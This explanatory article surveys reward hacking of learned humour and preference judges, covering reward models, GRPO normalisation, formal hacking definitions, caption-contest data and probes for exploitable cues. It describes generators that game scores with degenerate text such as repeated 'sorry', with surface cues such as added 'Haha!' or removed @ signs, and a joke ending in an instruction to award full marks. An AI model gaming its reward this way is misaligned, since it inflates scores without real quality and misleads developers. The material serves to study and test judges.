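# Reward hacking of learned humour and preference scores by generative models

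## Learned scores for humour and quality, and what it means to game them

Reward hacking of a learned score happens when a generative model gets a higher score from an automatic judge for its jokes, pictures or prose without improving them. In *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Lange (2026) reports that a humour judge gave the word "sorry", repeated 44 times, a higher score than natural cartoon captions. The 44 repeats are probably one "sorry" for each of the 44 cartoons in the validation set.

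When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on competition mathematics in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, a short program compared each final answer with the correct one and returned 1 or 0. No such program exists for cartoon captions. People can say which of two captions they find funnier, but not as fast as training requires. In the same work, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on open-ended requests produced 256 responses per batch (eight for each of 32 prompts), and every response needed a score. Lange's entire human study collected 920 rankings of three captions each, or 2,760 caption judgements, enough for about eleven such batches.

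A hand-written formula does not measure humour well either. According to incongruity-resolution theory, which Lange builds on, a joke sets up a clash of expectations and then gives the listener a reading that makes sense of it. Software can estimate the clash, for instance from how improbable the words are under a language model, but the resolution is harder to estimate. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, a preprint on humour in conversation, Larson (2026) tried a check for understandable surprise. It passed 13 of 50 replies with their words shuffled at random and 12 of 50 witty ones. Developers therefore learn the score from human choices, or take it from a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing.

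### Judges and the scores they give

A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human ratings or choices to turn an output into one number. That number is a preference score if it represents how much people would like the output. A language model can do the same job without its own set of ratings when it is prompted with the output and grading instructions. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way to compare responses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a detailed rubric to grade creative writing. Larson's humour score is the probability that a language model, continuing the conversation as the other participant, begins its next reply with laughter.

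Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. Each output has a score $s$, and the chance that people prefer A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance and a gap of two points gives it 88%. To train the network, developers collect pairs of outputs in which people preferred one, and minimise the sum of $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$ over all pairs. Lange gave more weight to pairs where the human vote had a wide margin, and added a term that ties the scores to the size of the human ratings.

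Without such an extra term, the loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it, and a score of 0.8 means little by itself. Lange warns against comparing raw scores across cartoons even with the term in place. The loss is also computed only on outputs that appear in the pairs. The network still scores strings unlike any of these, but no human choice directly informs those scores.

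### Optimising against a score

Most training against a judge pursues the same objective: a high expected score, minus a charge for moving away from the starting point.

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $r$ the judge's score, $\pi$ the generator in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over outputs sampled from $\pi$, measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, describes this penalty as the standard guard against over-optimisation, which means training past the point where true quality falls as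 the score rises. It used $\beta = 0.04$, and Lange started from the same value.

The penalty discourages drift but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the frozen copy produces a certain caption once in a thousand attempts, and the trained generator produces nothing else. The divergence is then the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9 nats, so with a $\beta$ of 0.04 the penalty is 0.28 points. Collapsing onto that caption earns a higher net reward than matching the frozen copy if the judge scores the caption more than 0.28 points above the frozen copy's average.

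Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first and needs no judge. The generator learns to predict, token by token, texts that people wrote. Lange used 69,581 captions from the top tenth of the human ratings. A later stage has to beat this fine-tuned baseline to show that the judge's score was useful.

In best-of-n sampling, the developer samples n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the generator unchanged. A larger n means stronger selection for high scores. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one of the methods in *DeepSeekMath*, also updates the generator by fine-tuning it on the samples that pass a check.

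Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. Its loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ in place of the score, so minimising it raises the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, each measured against the frozen copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO needs no separate reward model, though a judge can still supply the preference labels. In Lange's version, the generator wrote 50 captions per cartoon, which were ranked by a mixture of the humour judge's score and a surprise-and-relevance score. The top twelve served as the preferred captions and the bottom twelve as the rejected ones.

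Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples fresh outputs during training and makes those that scored better than expected more probable. A second network, the value model, predicts the expected score and is typically about as large as the generator. An output's advantage is its score minus the expected score. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by shifting the probability of any token.

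Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value model. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs, scores them all and uses the group's own average as the expectation. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in output $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, and Lange's standard setting was eight captions.

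### Four nearly equal jokes

Dividing by the standard deviation means that a joke scoring slightly above the rest of its group can affect the generator as much as one scoring far above it, which matters a good deal for humour. Suppose a judge gives four jokes the scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. The mean is 0.8025 and the standard deviation about 0.0043, so the first three jokes get an advantage of about −0.58 and the fourth gets about +1.73. If the fourth joke scores 1.00 instead, the mean rises to 0.85 and the standard deviation to about 0.087, but the four advantages are the same. If the extra 0.01 in the first case came from an exclamation mark that happens to raise the judge's score, the exclamation mark gets the full weight of the update for that prompt, because nothing else separates the jokes' scores.

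The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. With n−1 in the denominator of the variance, as in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), the advantages are −0.5 and +1.5, again in both cases. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero or nearly zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The constant dampens the effect only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant. In groups of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

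Li and colleagues model the score as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is true utility and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error with variance $\tau^2$, so the variance within a group is roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every prompt the same total weight, even when the outputs are about equally good and nearly all of the spread is error. When they left out the division, their model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative-writing prompts rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. These results are for chat and general prose judged by GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of what people would find funny. On mathematics with exact 0-or-1 rewards, the division made hardly any difference, which is consistent with noise being the problem.

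The same amplification occurs in other fields. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes an "illusory advantage" in image generators, where near-identical scores for images turn into large training signals. For software agents, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that when every attempt in a group fails at the task, small differences in an auxiliary bonus are amplified to full scale. Some developers use Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats that omission as the difference between the GRPO and Dr. GRPO objectives.

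The amplification does not necessarily ruin a training run. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, shows that one vote out of 40 can earn the same advantage as a hit that all 40 people named. But it calls this a worst case, and dividing by the group's spread still helped its 2-billion-parameter model. The harm depends on how often the outputs in a group are equally good, which may be often when the jokes come from a single fine-tuned generator.

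### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, the true one and a proxy, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ (a way of behaving; here, a generator). The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

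so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and is the reverse. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner ends up with one clean room instead of two. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen earns nothing.

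Unhackable cases like the second are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. A language model is a stochastic policy, so every imperfect humour judge is hackable in their sense. The definition covers only whether hacking is possible, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a particular training run has gone wrong.

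*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy as hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. The 2024 definition suits generators well because the fine-tuned baseline is a natural base policy. Everyday usage is wider and also covers a generator whose score rises while its jokes stay as funny as before. This wider sense is the useful one for humour, where the score has failed as much if the jokes stay the same as if they get worse.

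Lists of forms of reward hacking tend to be written with reference to agents. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) has six categories, including interfering with the reward mechanism and exploiting bugs in the environment. A generator that only submits work to a judge has fewer ways to hack its reward. Four of them are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

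Choosing the highest-scoring joke favours jokes that the judge has overrated by chance, even if the judge's only flaw is imprecision. If ten jokes are equally funny and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top score will on average be 0.15 above the average score. With a hundred jokes, the gap will be 0.25. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so "random" here means that the error follows no identifiable feature of the text, and a second judge trained on separate data has a fair chance of not repeating it. These errors make the real gain smaller than the score suggests, but they do not turn it into a loss. If the jokes' true funniness varies as much as the judge's errors, about half of the winner's lead is real.

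When a learned scorer responds to surface cues, its errors follow a pattern that a generator can learn and exploit on every prompt. Lange found that his judge gave lower scores to captions containing an @ sign, which was usually left over from an entrant's name. Removing the sign and the text after it raised the score by 0.38 on average over 642 captions, though the joke had not changed. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* reports that HPSv2, a reward model for pictures, encourages over-saturated colours. This kind of exploitation is easy to overlook because the output is still recognisably a joke or a picture.

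Lange's generators also produced degenerate captions, including "myth myth myth" and strings made only of spaces, and the judge scored these above ordinary captions. He suspected this was because the judge had been trained only on well-formed captions. The Bradley-Terry loss had never trained it to score such text low, and hard optimisation leads generators into regions where the score isn't based on human choices.

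The last way to game a score is to influence the judge through the text it reads. A joke could end with an instruction to award full marks, and a prompted language model might follow it. Larson documented a subtler version. His laughter-predicting judge reads the whole conversation, and when the partner had laughed earlier, the generator's humour score on the following turns rose by about 0.10, whatever the generator had written. He showed this with controlled edits to the transcript, and does not claim that the trained generator discovered it. This kind of influence is hard to separate from surface cues. Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the log-probability of laughter by 6.36 nats, a factor of nearly 600, which could be seen as the effect of a cue in the reply or as priming of the model that continues it. Skalse and colleagues likewise find the usual distinction between tampering with a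 reward and gaming it somewhat imprecise.

None of this makes a rising score suspect by itself. If people who cannot see the scores prefer the new jokes to those of the fine-tuned baseline, the generator has improved, even if its captions also became shorter or drier. A feature that raises the score may also make a joke funnier to people. Larson allows that laughter cues might add to human amusement, which his probes did not test.

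Differences of taste can also be mistaken for gaming. Voters in the New Yorker's caption contest preferred "Have you considered the possibility that you are three separate people?" to "Okay, Id and Ego, how do you feel about what Superego just said?" Lange's judge predicted the opposite. It scored the first −0.41 and the second +0.66, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means about a 74% chance that people would choose the second. But both captions fit the drawing. Of the judge's ten largest disagreements with people, Lange says three look like matters of taste, including this one. Unlike a page of "sorry", which would please no one, more captions like the second would please some readers and lose others.

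## Building a judge and measuring how well it agrees with people

Much of the research on humour judges draws on a single competition, the New Yorker's caption contest. Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, readers submit captions, and other readers rate them online. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released eight years of these ratings, covering 365 contests, more than 2.2 million captions and about 284 million votes.

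Voters rate each caption unfunny (1 point), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average caption scores 1.21, so at least 79% of the votes on such a caption are for "unfunny". Even the ten best captions in a contest average 1.82, which is below "somewhat funny". Before the vote, the magazine's staff remove entries that are offensive or aren't humorous. The data therefore contain hardly any broken text, so a judge trained on them has little chance to learn that broken text is bad.

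### From votes to training pairs

A contest attracts about 6,000 captions, most of them poor, and showing them at random would waste votes and bore the voters. The website instead uses a bandit algorithm, a rule that keeps trying every option but returns more often to those that do well. The basic version shows the caption with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_x + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4N_x^2)}{N_x}}$$

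where $\hat{\mu}_x$ is the caption's average rating so far and $N_x$ is its number of ratings. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is 0.49 after 85 ratings and 0.19 after 821, so a caption averaging 1.1 over 85 ratings gets about the same priority as one averaging 1.4 over 821. Those are typical counts: the top 5% of captions receive 821 ratings on average and the bottom half about 85.

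As a result, the averages of good captions are much more precise than those of bad ones. Suppose individual votes on a caption have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of its average (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of votes) is then 0.017 after 821 votes and 0.054 after 85.

To make a preference pair, developers take two captions for the same cartoon and keep them only if their averages differ by more than chance would easily explain:

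$$\bar{r}_w - \bar{r}_l \;\ge\; k\sqrt{SE_w^2 + SE_l^2}$$

Here $\bar{r}_w$ and $\bar{r}_l$ are the average ratings of the winner and the loser, and $SE$ is the standard error. Zhang and colleagues set $k$ to 3, while Lange chose 1.5 to get more pairs. For the two captions in the example, the required gap is 0.17 points with the stricter rule and 0.085 with the looser one. If the errors are normally distributed, a pair that only just passes has about a 0.1% chance of a wrong label under the stricter rule and about a 7% chance under the looser one. (The 2024 paper writes "standard deviation" in its formula. It presumably means the standard error, because with the spread of individual votes the required gap would usually exceed the whole two-point scale.)

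Lange also dropped captions with fewer than 50 votes. He divided each contest into the top 5%, the bottom 20% and everything in between, and drew the two captions in each pair from different bands. This gave him 100 pairs per cartoon, or about 14,000 from 140 training cartoons.

Both rules discard close calls, which makes the labels cleaner but gives the judge little training on captions of similar quality. When one generator writes all the captions, the judge mostly has to compare captions like these. Discarding close calls from the test data also makes the judge's accuracy look higher than it will be in use.

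### How reliably people and models pick the funnier caption

Zhang and colleagues used 200 contests to test whether people and language models could tell a top-ten caption from one ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th, which is still roughly the top sixth of a typical contest. In a second version, the judge saw all ten captions from each range and chose the funnier group.

| Judge | Single pairs | Groups of ten |
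|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, shown the cartoon | 60.8% | about 57% |
| GPT-4o, shown the cartoon | 60.5% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given a description written by a person | 66.5% | 77.5% |
| A former New Yorker cartoon editor | not tested | 94.3% |

The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The differences between judges on single pairs are also uncertain, because with 200 pairs each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. That is too large to show that GPT-4 Turbo was better than the crowd workers.

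The crowd workers' low score reflects how the task defines the correct answer, which is the average opinion of hundreds of voters. One person's taste predicts that average only moderately well. A judge can in principle do better than an individual because it can learn what the whole audience tends to like. Accuracy against averaged votes is therefore a different measurement from accuracy against individual choices, which has a lower ceiling.

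The editor could have scored 94% on groups with an accuracy of only 69% on single pairs, if his errors on different captions were independent and normally distributed. Averaging ten captions per group would then shrink the error by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. Under the same assumptions, GPT-4 Turbo's 66.5% on single pairs should have become about 91% on groups, but it reached only 77.5%. Probably either some of its errors were common to the whole group or it did not weigh all ten captions. If the editor's judgements also fell short of perfect averaging, his accuracy on single pairs would have to be above 69%.

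In group comparisons, the GPT-4 models were strongly biased towards the option labelled A, and sometimes chose it even after the researchers swapped the groups. The researchers corrected for this by fitting the required margin between the log-probabilities of A and B on a small validation set. GPT-4 Turbo got 67% of single pairs right from text descriptions generated by GPT-4o, but 60.5% when it also received the cartoon. It got 61.5% with a blank image in place of the cartoon, so the drop probably had little to do with misreading the drawing.

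All these tests used captions written by people, and the same judges were less reliable on captions written by a model. GPT-4 Turbo rated ten captions by Claude 3 Opus funnier than the human top ten in 54.4% of 91 contests. Crowd workers preferred Claude's captions 35.4% of the time, and the expert 1.6% of the time. He found the human captions better phrased and more concise, regardless of whether they were funny. A developer who had tested GPT-4 Turbo only on human captions would have seen its 77.5% accuracy but missed that it rated Claude's captions more highly than people did.

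Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the caption pairs. Seven starting models reached between 72.3% and 74.2% accuracy, which suggests that the choice of starting model did not limit accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's 67% because the pairs were different. Here the only requirement was a large gap between the two ratings, so a good caption could be paired with a very weak one, whereas in the earlier test even the lower-ranked caption had placed above five sixths of the entries.

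### A caption judge in detail

Lange built his judge on BLIP-2, a model that processes images and text together. He left BLIP-2 unchanged and trained only a small output layer that produces the score, because training the whole model led to severe overfitting. On 47 cartoons held out from training, the judge's pairwise accuracy was 64.65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.1% to 66.2%. On the training cartoons it was 69.05%, so the remaining overfitting was modest.

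He treated a different number as more important: Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. Take every possible pair of captions for a cartoon, and count the pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people ($C$) and those that it puts in the opposite order ($D$). Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Four captions form six pairs. If the judge's ranking differs from the human one only in the order of two adjacent captions, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

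The judge's average tau within a cartoon was 0.129 on the test set. The share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, or about 56%. This conversion is approximate because Lange used tau-b, which adjusts for ties. The 56% is well below 64.65% because tau includes the close pairs that the pair-selection rule excludes.

His second judge provides a check on this explanation. It scored news headlines in which someone had replaced one word to make them funny. Most headlines had only one edited version, so he had few pairs and did not filter out the close ones. Without the filter, the two measures agree, since the judge's validation accuracy was 56.8% and its tau of 0.141 corresponds to an accuracy of 57%.

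The lower figure, 56%, is the relevant one for reinforcement learning. GRPO with groups of eight captions compares 28 pairs per cartoon, and the judge would order about 16 of them correctly. If scores and ratings were both normally distributed, a tau of 0.129 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.20. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight captions would then raise the expected human rating by about 0.04 points on the three-point scale, compared with 0.18 points for a perfect judge. These estimates are rough because real ratings are not normally distributed, with a few captions rated far above the rest.

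The judge was also weakest on those outstanding captions, which are the kind that training is meant to move a generator towards. When Lange grouped captions by their human rating, tau fell as the captions got funnier. Pairwise accuracy mostly rose, probably because a very funny caption tends to be rated far above the one it is paired with. On the test set it dropped in the funniest group, but that group had few captions, so the drop is uncertain. The judge also never scored a caption more than five standard deviations above its cartoon's average, while the best human-rated captions were up to ten above.

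#### What the judge rewarded

In five of its ten largest disagreements with people, Lange's judge scored a generic, well-formed caption higher than one that depended on a detail of the drawing. One cartoon shows hunters camped on a mammoth's back. Voters preferred "Pachydermatologists", which makes sense only if the hunters are skin parasites, to "I prefer it to the spray". The judge scored the first caption −0.86 and the second +0.93, which implies an 86% probability that people would choose the second.

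Five of the ten winning captions had also lost points for unusual form, such as dialect spelling, a typing error or a length of about 145 characters. Three of those five also depended on the drawing, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Because the ten pairs were the most extreme disagreements, they show what kinds of error the judge could make but not how often it made them.

In a larger test, removing the @ sign and the text after it from 642 captions raised their scores by an average of 0.38 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Scores rose for 70.5% of the captions and fell for 25.8%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the average gain would give a cleaned caption a 59% chance of beating its otherwise identical original. The test does not show whether the sign or the name after it caused the penalty. Voters may also have disliked captions that ended with somebody's name. If so,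 the judge had learned something true about the votes that would not help it recognise a good joke.

The headline judge had largely memorised its training examples, since it ordered 97% of those pairs correctly but only 56.8% of the validation pairs. Lange looked at the 25 validation headlines with the largest errors. One said that Puerto Rican migration could shape "Florida politics", which the edit changed to "tree politics". People gave it 0.4 out of 3, but the judge predicted 2.94. Another had a butler bringing Donald Trump a Coke, which the edit changed to a comb. People gave that 2.6, presumably because of the familiar jokes about his hair, but the judge predicted 0.23. The judge scored a word highly for being out of place, whether or not it made sense there. In terms of incongruity-resolution theory, it responded to the incongruity and missed the resolution. These were again the worst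 cases, but the pattern is consistent among them.

### Other settings and other audiences

A judge that works on captions may not work on other humour. Larson trained a judge called Jestimator on the New Yorker ratings, using each caption's percentile rank within its contest as the target. It learned to rank captions from contests outside its training data. He then gave it replies from simulated workplace conversations, along with the partner's preceding messages, and compared its rankings with those of his laughter-predicting judge. The two judges' rankings correlated negatively within each of these categories of partner message: teasing, jokes, complaints, swearing and remarks about something odd.

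This is a warning about transfer, but it does not prove that Jestimator was the inaccurate judge. The second judge is a language model, and laughter elsewhere in the conversation can inflate its scores. Larson does not report how strong the correlation was. He had Claude compare selected replies that the two judges had ranked in opposite orders, but that only adds a third model's judgement. The human evidence comes from one author, who favoured the laughter-predicting judge when he had a preference. He had received feedback along the way, the conversations were repetitive, and "no preference" meant that neither reply was funny. Larson did not use Jestimator for training and does not claim that the result holds for a wider audience.

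The change of format may have caused part of the problem, since a cartoon description and a caption look very different from a chat. But transfer can also fail between collections of written jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) found this in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, using three sets of human preferences. These came from votes on the discussion site Reddit, assessors recruited through the company Scale AI, and visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people choose between two machine-written one-liners.

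Their judge works in two steps. A language model first describes how the two jokes in each training pair differ, and the researchers condense these descriptions into 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. For a new pair, a language model states which joke has more of each feature, and a simple regression turns the answers into a prediction. Its accuracy depended heavily on where the training preferences came from:

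| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The judge trained on Reddit was the most accurate on its own data but close to chance on the other two sets. Reddit votes partly reflect when a joke appeared and how many people saw it, and a judge can learn these patterns without learning much about humour. The judge trained on Scale AI had the lowest accuracy on its own data, yet it was more accurate on both of the other sets than on its own. High accuracy on held-out data from the same source is therefore weak evidence that a judge has learned something general.

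The study also asked a language model directly which joke was better. Its answers agreed with people on 41% of the Reddit pairs, 32% of the Scale AI pairs and 37% of the Humor Arena pairs, whereas guessing would give 50%. Either the model tended to prefer the jokes people liked less, or the study counted something other than wrong choices, such as unusable answers, as errors. Until it is clear which, the figures are poor evidence that direct prompting is worse than guessing. The Humor Arena accuracies exclude comparisons in which the visitor found both jokes good or both bad, so they overstate how well a judge would do on everything visitors saw.

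#### Whose taste the score represents

Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that humour labels are better understood as samples from a range of preferences than as the truth about a joke. An average hides that range. Suppose voters rate captions from 1 (unfunny) to 3 (funny). If 40% give one caption a 2, 20% give another a 3, and everyone else gives each a 1, both captions average 1.4. A judge trained on averages is therefore trained to score them the same, even though a developer would choose the first to amuse many people mildly and the second to make a few people really laugh.

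Disagreement also varies from joke to joke. In Lange's human study, 46 participants ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. He measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). W ranged from near zero on some cartoons to above 0.6 on others, and was 0.24 or lower on seven of the 20. With this many raters, a W of 0.24 means that two people's rankings correlate at about 0.22 on average. One caption with low agreement mentioned a salt lake in Utah, and getting the joke required knowing that people test very fast vehicles on salt flats. Lange thinks such gaps in knowledge are the main cause of the disagreement. The participants, most of them under 30, may also differ from the people who vote on the New Yorker's website.

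The choice of audience became a practical problem in a 2026 competition called MWAHAHA (SemEval 2026 Task 1). It was the first task devoted to generating humour in SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing. In its text subtask, systems wrote jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese about a given headline or with given words, and people chose between jokes from two systems. Tikhonov and Ivanov planned to fit their judge to the competition's audience using labels from the trial phase, but the competition's workflow didn't allow this, so they used the Humor Arena preferences instead.

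Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, with the same 17 features in all three languages. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the judge, which chose among 50 candidates per prompt written by Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The ranking does not show how well a random choice from those candidates would have done. Success on headlines also may not carry over to other kinds of prompt. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humour by language models, combines the task's 300 English headline prompts with 400 prompts from eight kinds of input, including everyday life, abstract concepts and quoted dialogue.

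### What to measure before training

The test pairs should come from cartoons or prompts that were not used to train the judge, and they should include pairs that people rated similarly. Accuracy is most useful when the developer reports it separately for small and large gaps in human rating, alongside tau within each prompt. The developer also needs to report human accuracy on the same pairs. A judge with 61% accuracy would match the individual crowd workers in the 2024 test, although that figure would look poor in isolation.

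Next, people should rate the fine-tuned baseline's own outputs, since those are what the judge will score when training begins. Lange's judge gave the baseline's captions a 60% win rate against human ones, but participants in his study preferred the baseline's caption only 25% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the participants saw only human captions from the top tenth. Even so, the judge's figure would have misled a developer about the starting point.

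Such a test can be small if the judge is good. About 85 independent pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing 65% accuracy from guessing at the usual 5% significance level. For 56% accuracy, about 540 pairs are needed. Both outputs in a pair should come from the same prompt, as they will in training, and some pairs should include the judge's top choice from a group, because training will reinforce that output most.

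When the judge is a prompted language model, the developer should also swap the order of the two options and score the same text more than once. Larson's laughter-predicting judge could give different scores to an identical conversation. With its original settings, two consecutive scores differed with a standard deviation of 1.19 nats. A setting intended to make results independent of how the server groups its requests reduced this to 0.11. When 200 requests ran at once, however, the variation was 1.4 to 1.7 nats with or without the setting. Noise of that size could decide which of several similar replies gets rewarded. Larson's training runs sent 24 requests at a time, and he did not measure the variation at that level.

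Another useful check is how much of the score simple features can predict. Larson did this for 12,800 training conversations, comparing those in the same group. Nineteen observable features together explained 10% of the variation in the humour score, and the partner's laughter was the strongest single predictor. Features of the generator's own replies explained only 1.2%. With a figure this low, the rest of the score could reflect humour, noise or a cue that nobody thought to include. A high figure would be a clear reason to revise the judge before training, because a generator can change length or punctuation much more easily than it can improve its jokes.

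## Testing a judge for exploitable cues before training

Features of the generator's own replies explained little of Larson's humour score, but adding a single word to a reply could raise the score far more than any of his training runs did. A regression on existing outputs reflects how often the generator already uses a cue, which training can change. To learn how a cue would affect the score if the generator used it all the time, the developer has to add it to replies and score them.

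### The procedure

The developer starts with a few hundred real contexts, such as conversations in which the generator has already replied. One edit to each output, such as an extra word at the end, should leave its quality unchanged. The judge scores both versions under the settings that training will use. For outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an edit $e$, the mean shift is

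$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i, e(y_i)) - r(x_i, y_i)\big]$$

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual shifts, the 95% confidence interval for the mean shift is about $\bar{\Delta} \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. Each output is compared with itself, so it doesn't matter that some outputs are better than others.

The developer also needs neutral controls, which are edits of the same form that should not affect the score. If adding "Okay." to the end of a reply changes the score as much as adding "Haha!" does, the judge is responding to the extra word rather than the laughter.

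The test also needs edits that damage the output and should lower its score, because a judge that gave every text the same score would pass every check that uses harmless edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that makes both kinds of edit. It changes the spacing, wording or length of a response while keeping the content, and it also rewrites responses in ways that reverse the correct verdict.

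A script can add a word to an answer, but making the answer vaguer or more technical usually takes a language model, which tends to change other things too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by rewriting each answer twice. The model first rewrites the answer to add the feature, then rewrites that version to remove it. The judge compares the two rewrites instead of using the original, so both versions carry the model's habits of phrasing.

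### Larson's office conversations

Larson's preprint is the most detailed example for humour. In his simulated conversations, two language models share an office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. One model, the generator, is told to reply naturally in one or two sentences but is not told to be funny. The other plays a colleague who, on selected turns, jokes, teases, complains, swears in frustration or points out something odd.

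Larson calls his laughter-predicting judge the audience model. It is a third language model, which plays the colleague after each of the generator's replies. If $L_j$ is the natural logarithm of the probability of laughter after reply $j$, that reply scores $t_j$, and the humour score $T$ of a conversation with $m$ replies is the average:

$$t_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{L_j}{18.4}\right), \qquad T = \frac{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_m}{m}$$

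Larson calls $T$ "taste". The natural logarithm of one in 100 million is about −18.4, so a laugh with that probability or less counts as 0 and a laugh that is certain counts as 1.

The logarithm also makes $T$ highly sensitive to changes between tiny probabilities. In one of Larson's evaluations, $L$ averaged about −14.3, which corresponds to a probability of laughter of one in 1.6 million and a $T$ of about 0.22. If that probability rose to one in 2,800, $T$ would rise by about 0.35, although the audience model would still almost never output laughter.

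For evaluation, Larson combines humour with other requirements in a session score:

$$C = F\,(1 - S)\,(1 + 0.5\,T)\,B$$

$F$ is the share of replies that score as sufficiently on topic on an automatic measure, and $S$ is the generator's highest score for repeating itself. $B$ is 1 if every reply passes two format checks, and 0 otherwise. One check is for Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and the other is for text between asterisks. A single failed check sets the whole score to zero, while humour can raise it by at most half. $C$ can rise without any change in $T$ if conversations become tidier. Training used a weighted sum of similar terms.

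#### Added laughter

Larson added "Haha!" to the generator's reply in 500 stored conversations. $L$ rose by 6.36 nats on average (95% confidence interval 5.90 to 6.82), and it rose in 88% of the conversations. Adding a laughing emoji raised $L$ by 5.75 nats.

The width of the interval implies that the individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 5 nats, so the effect varied greatly between conversations. An earlier run of the same probe on 50 contexts gave 7.31 nats, but with that much variation, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.5 nats either way.

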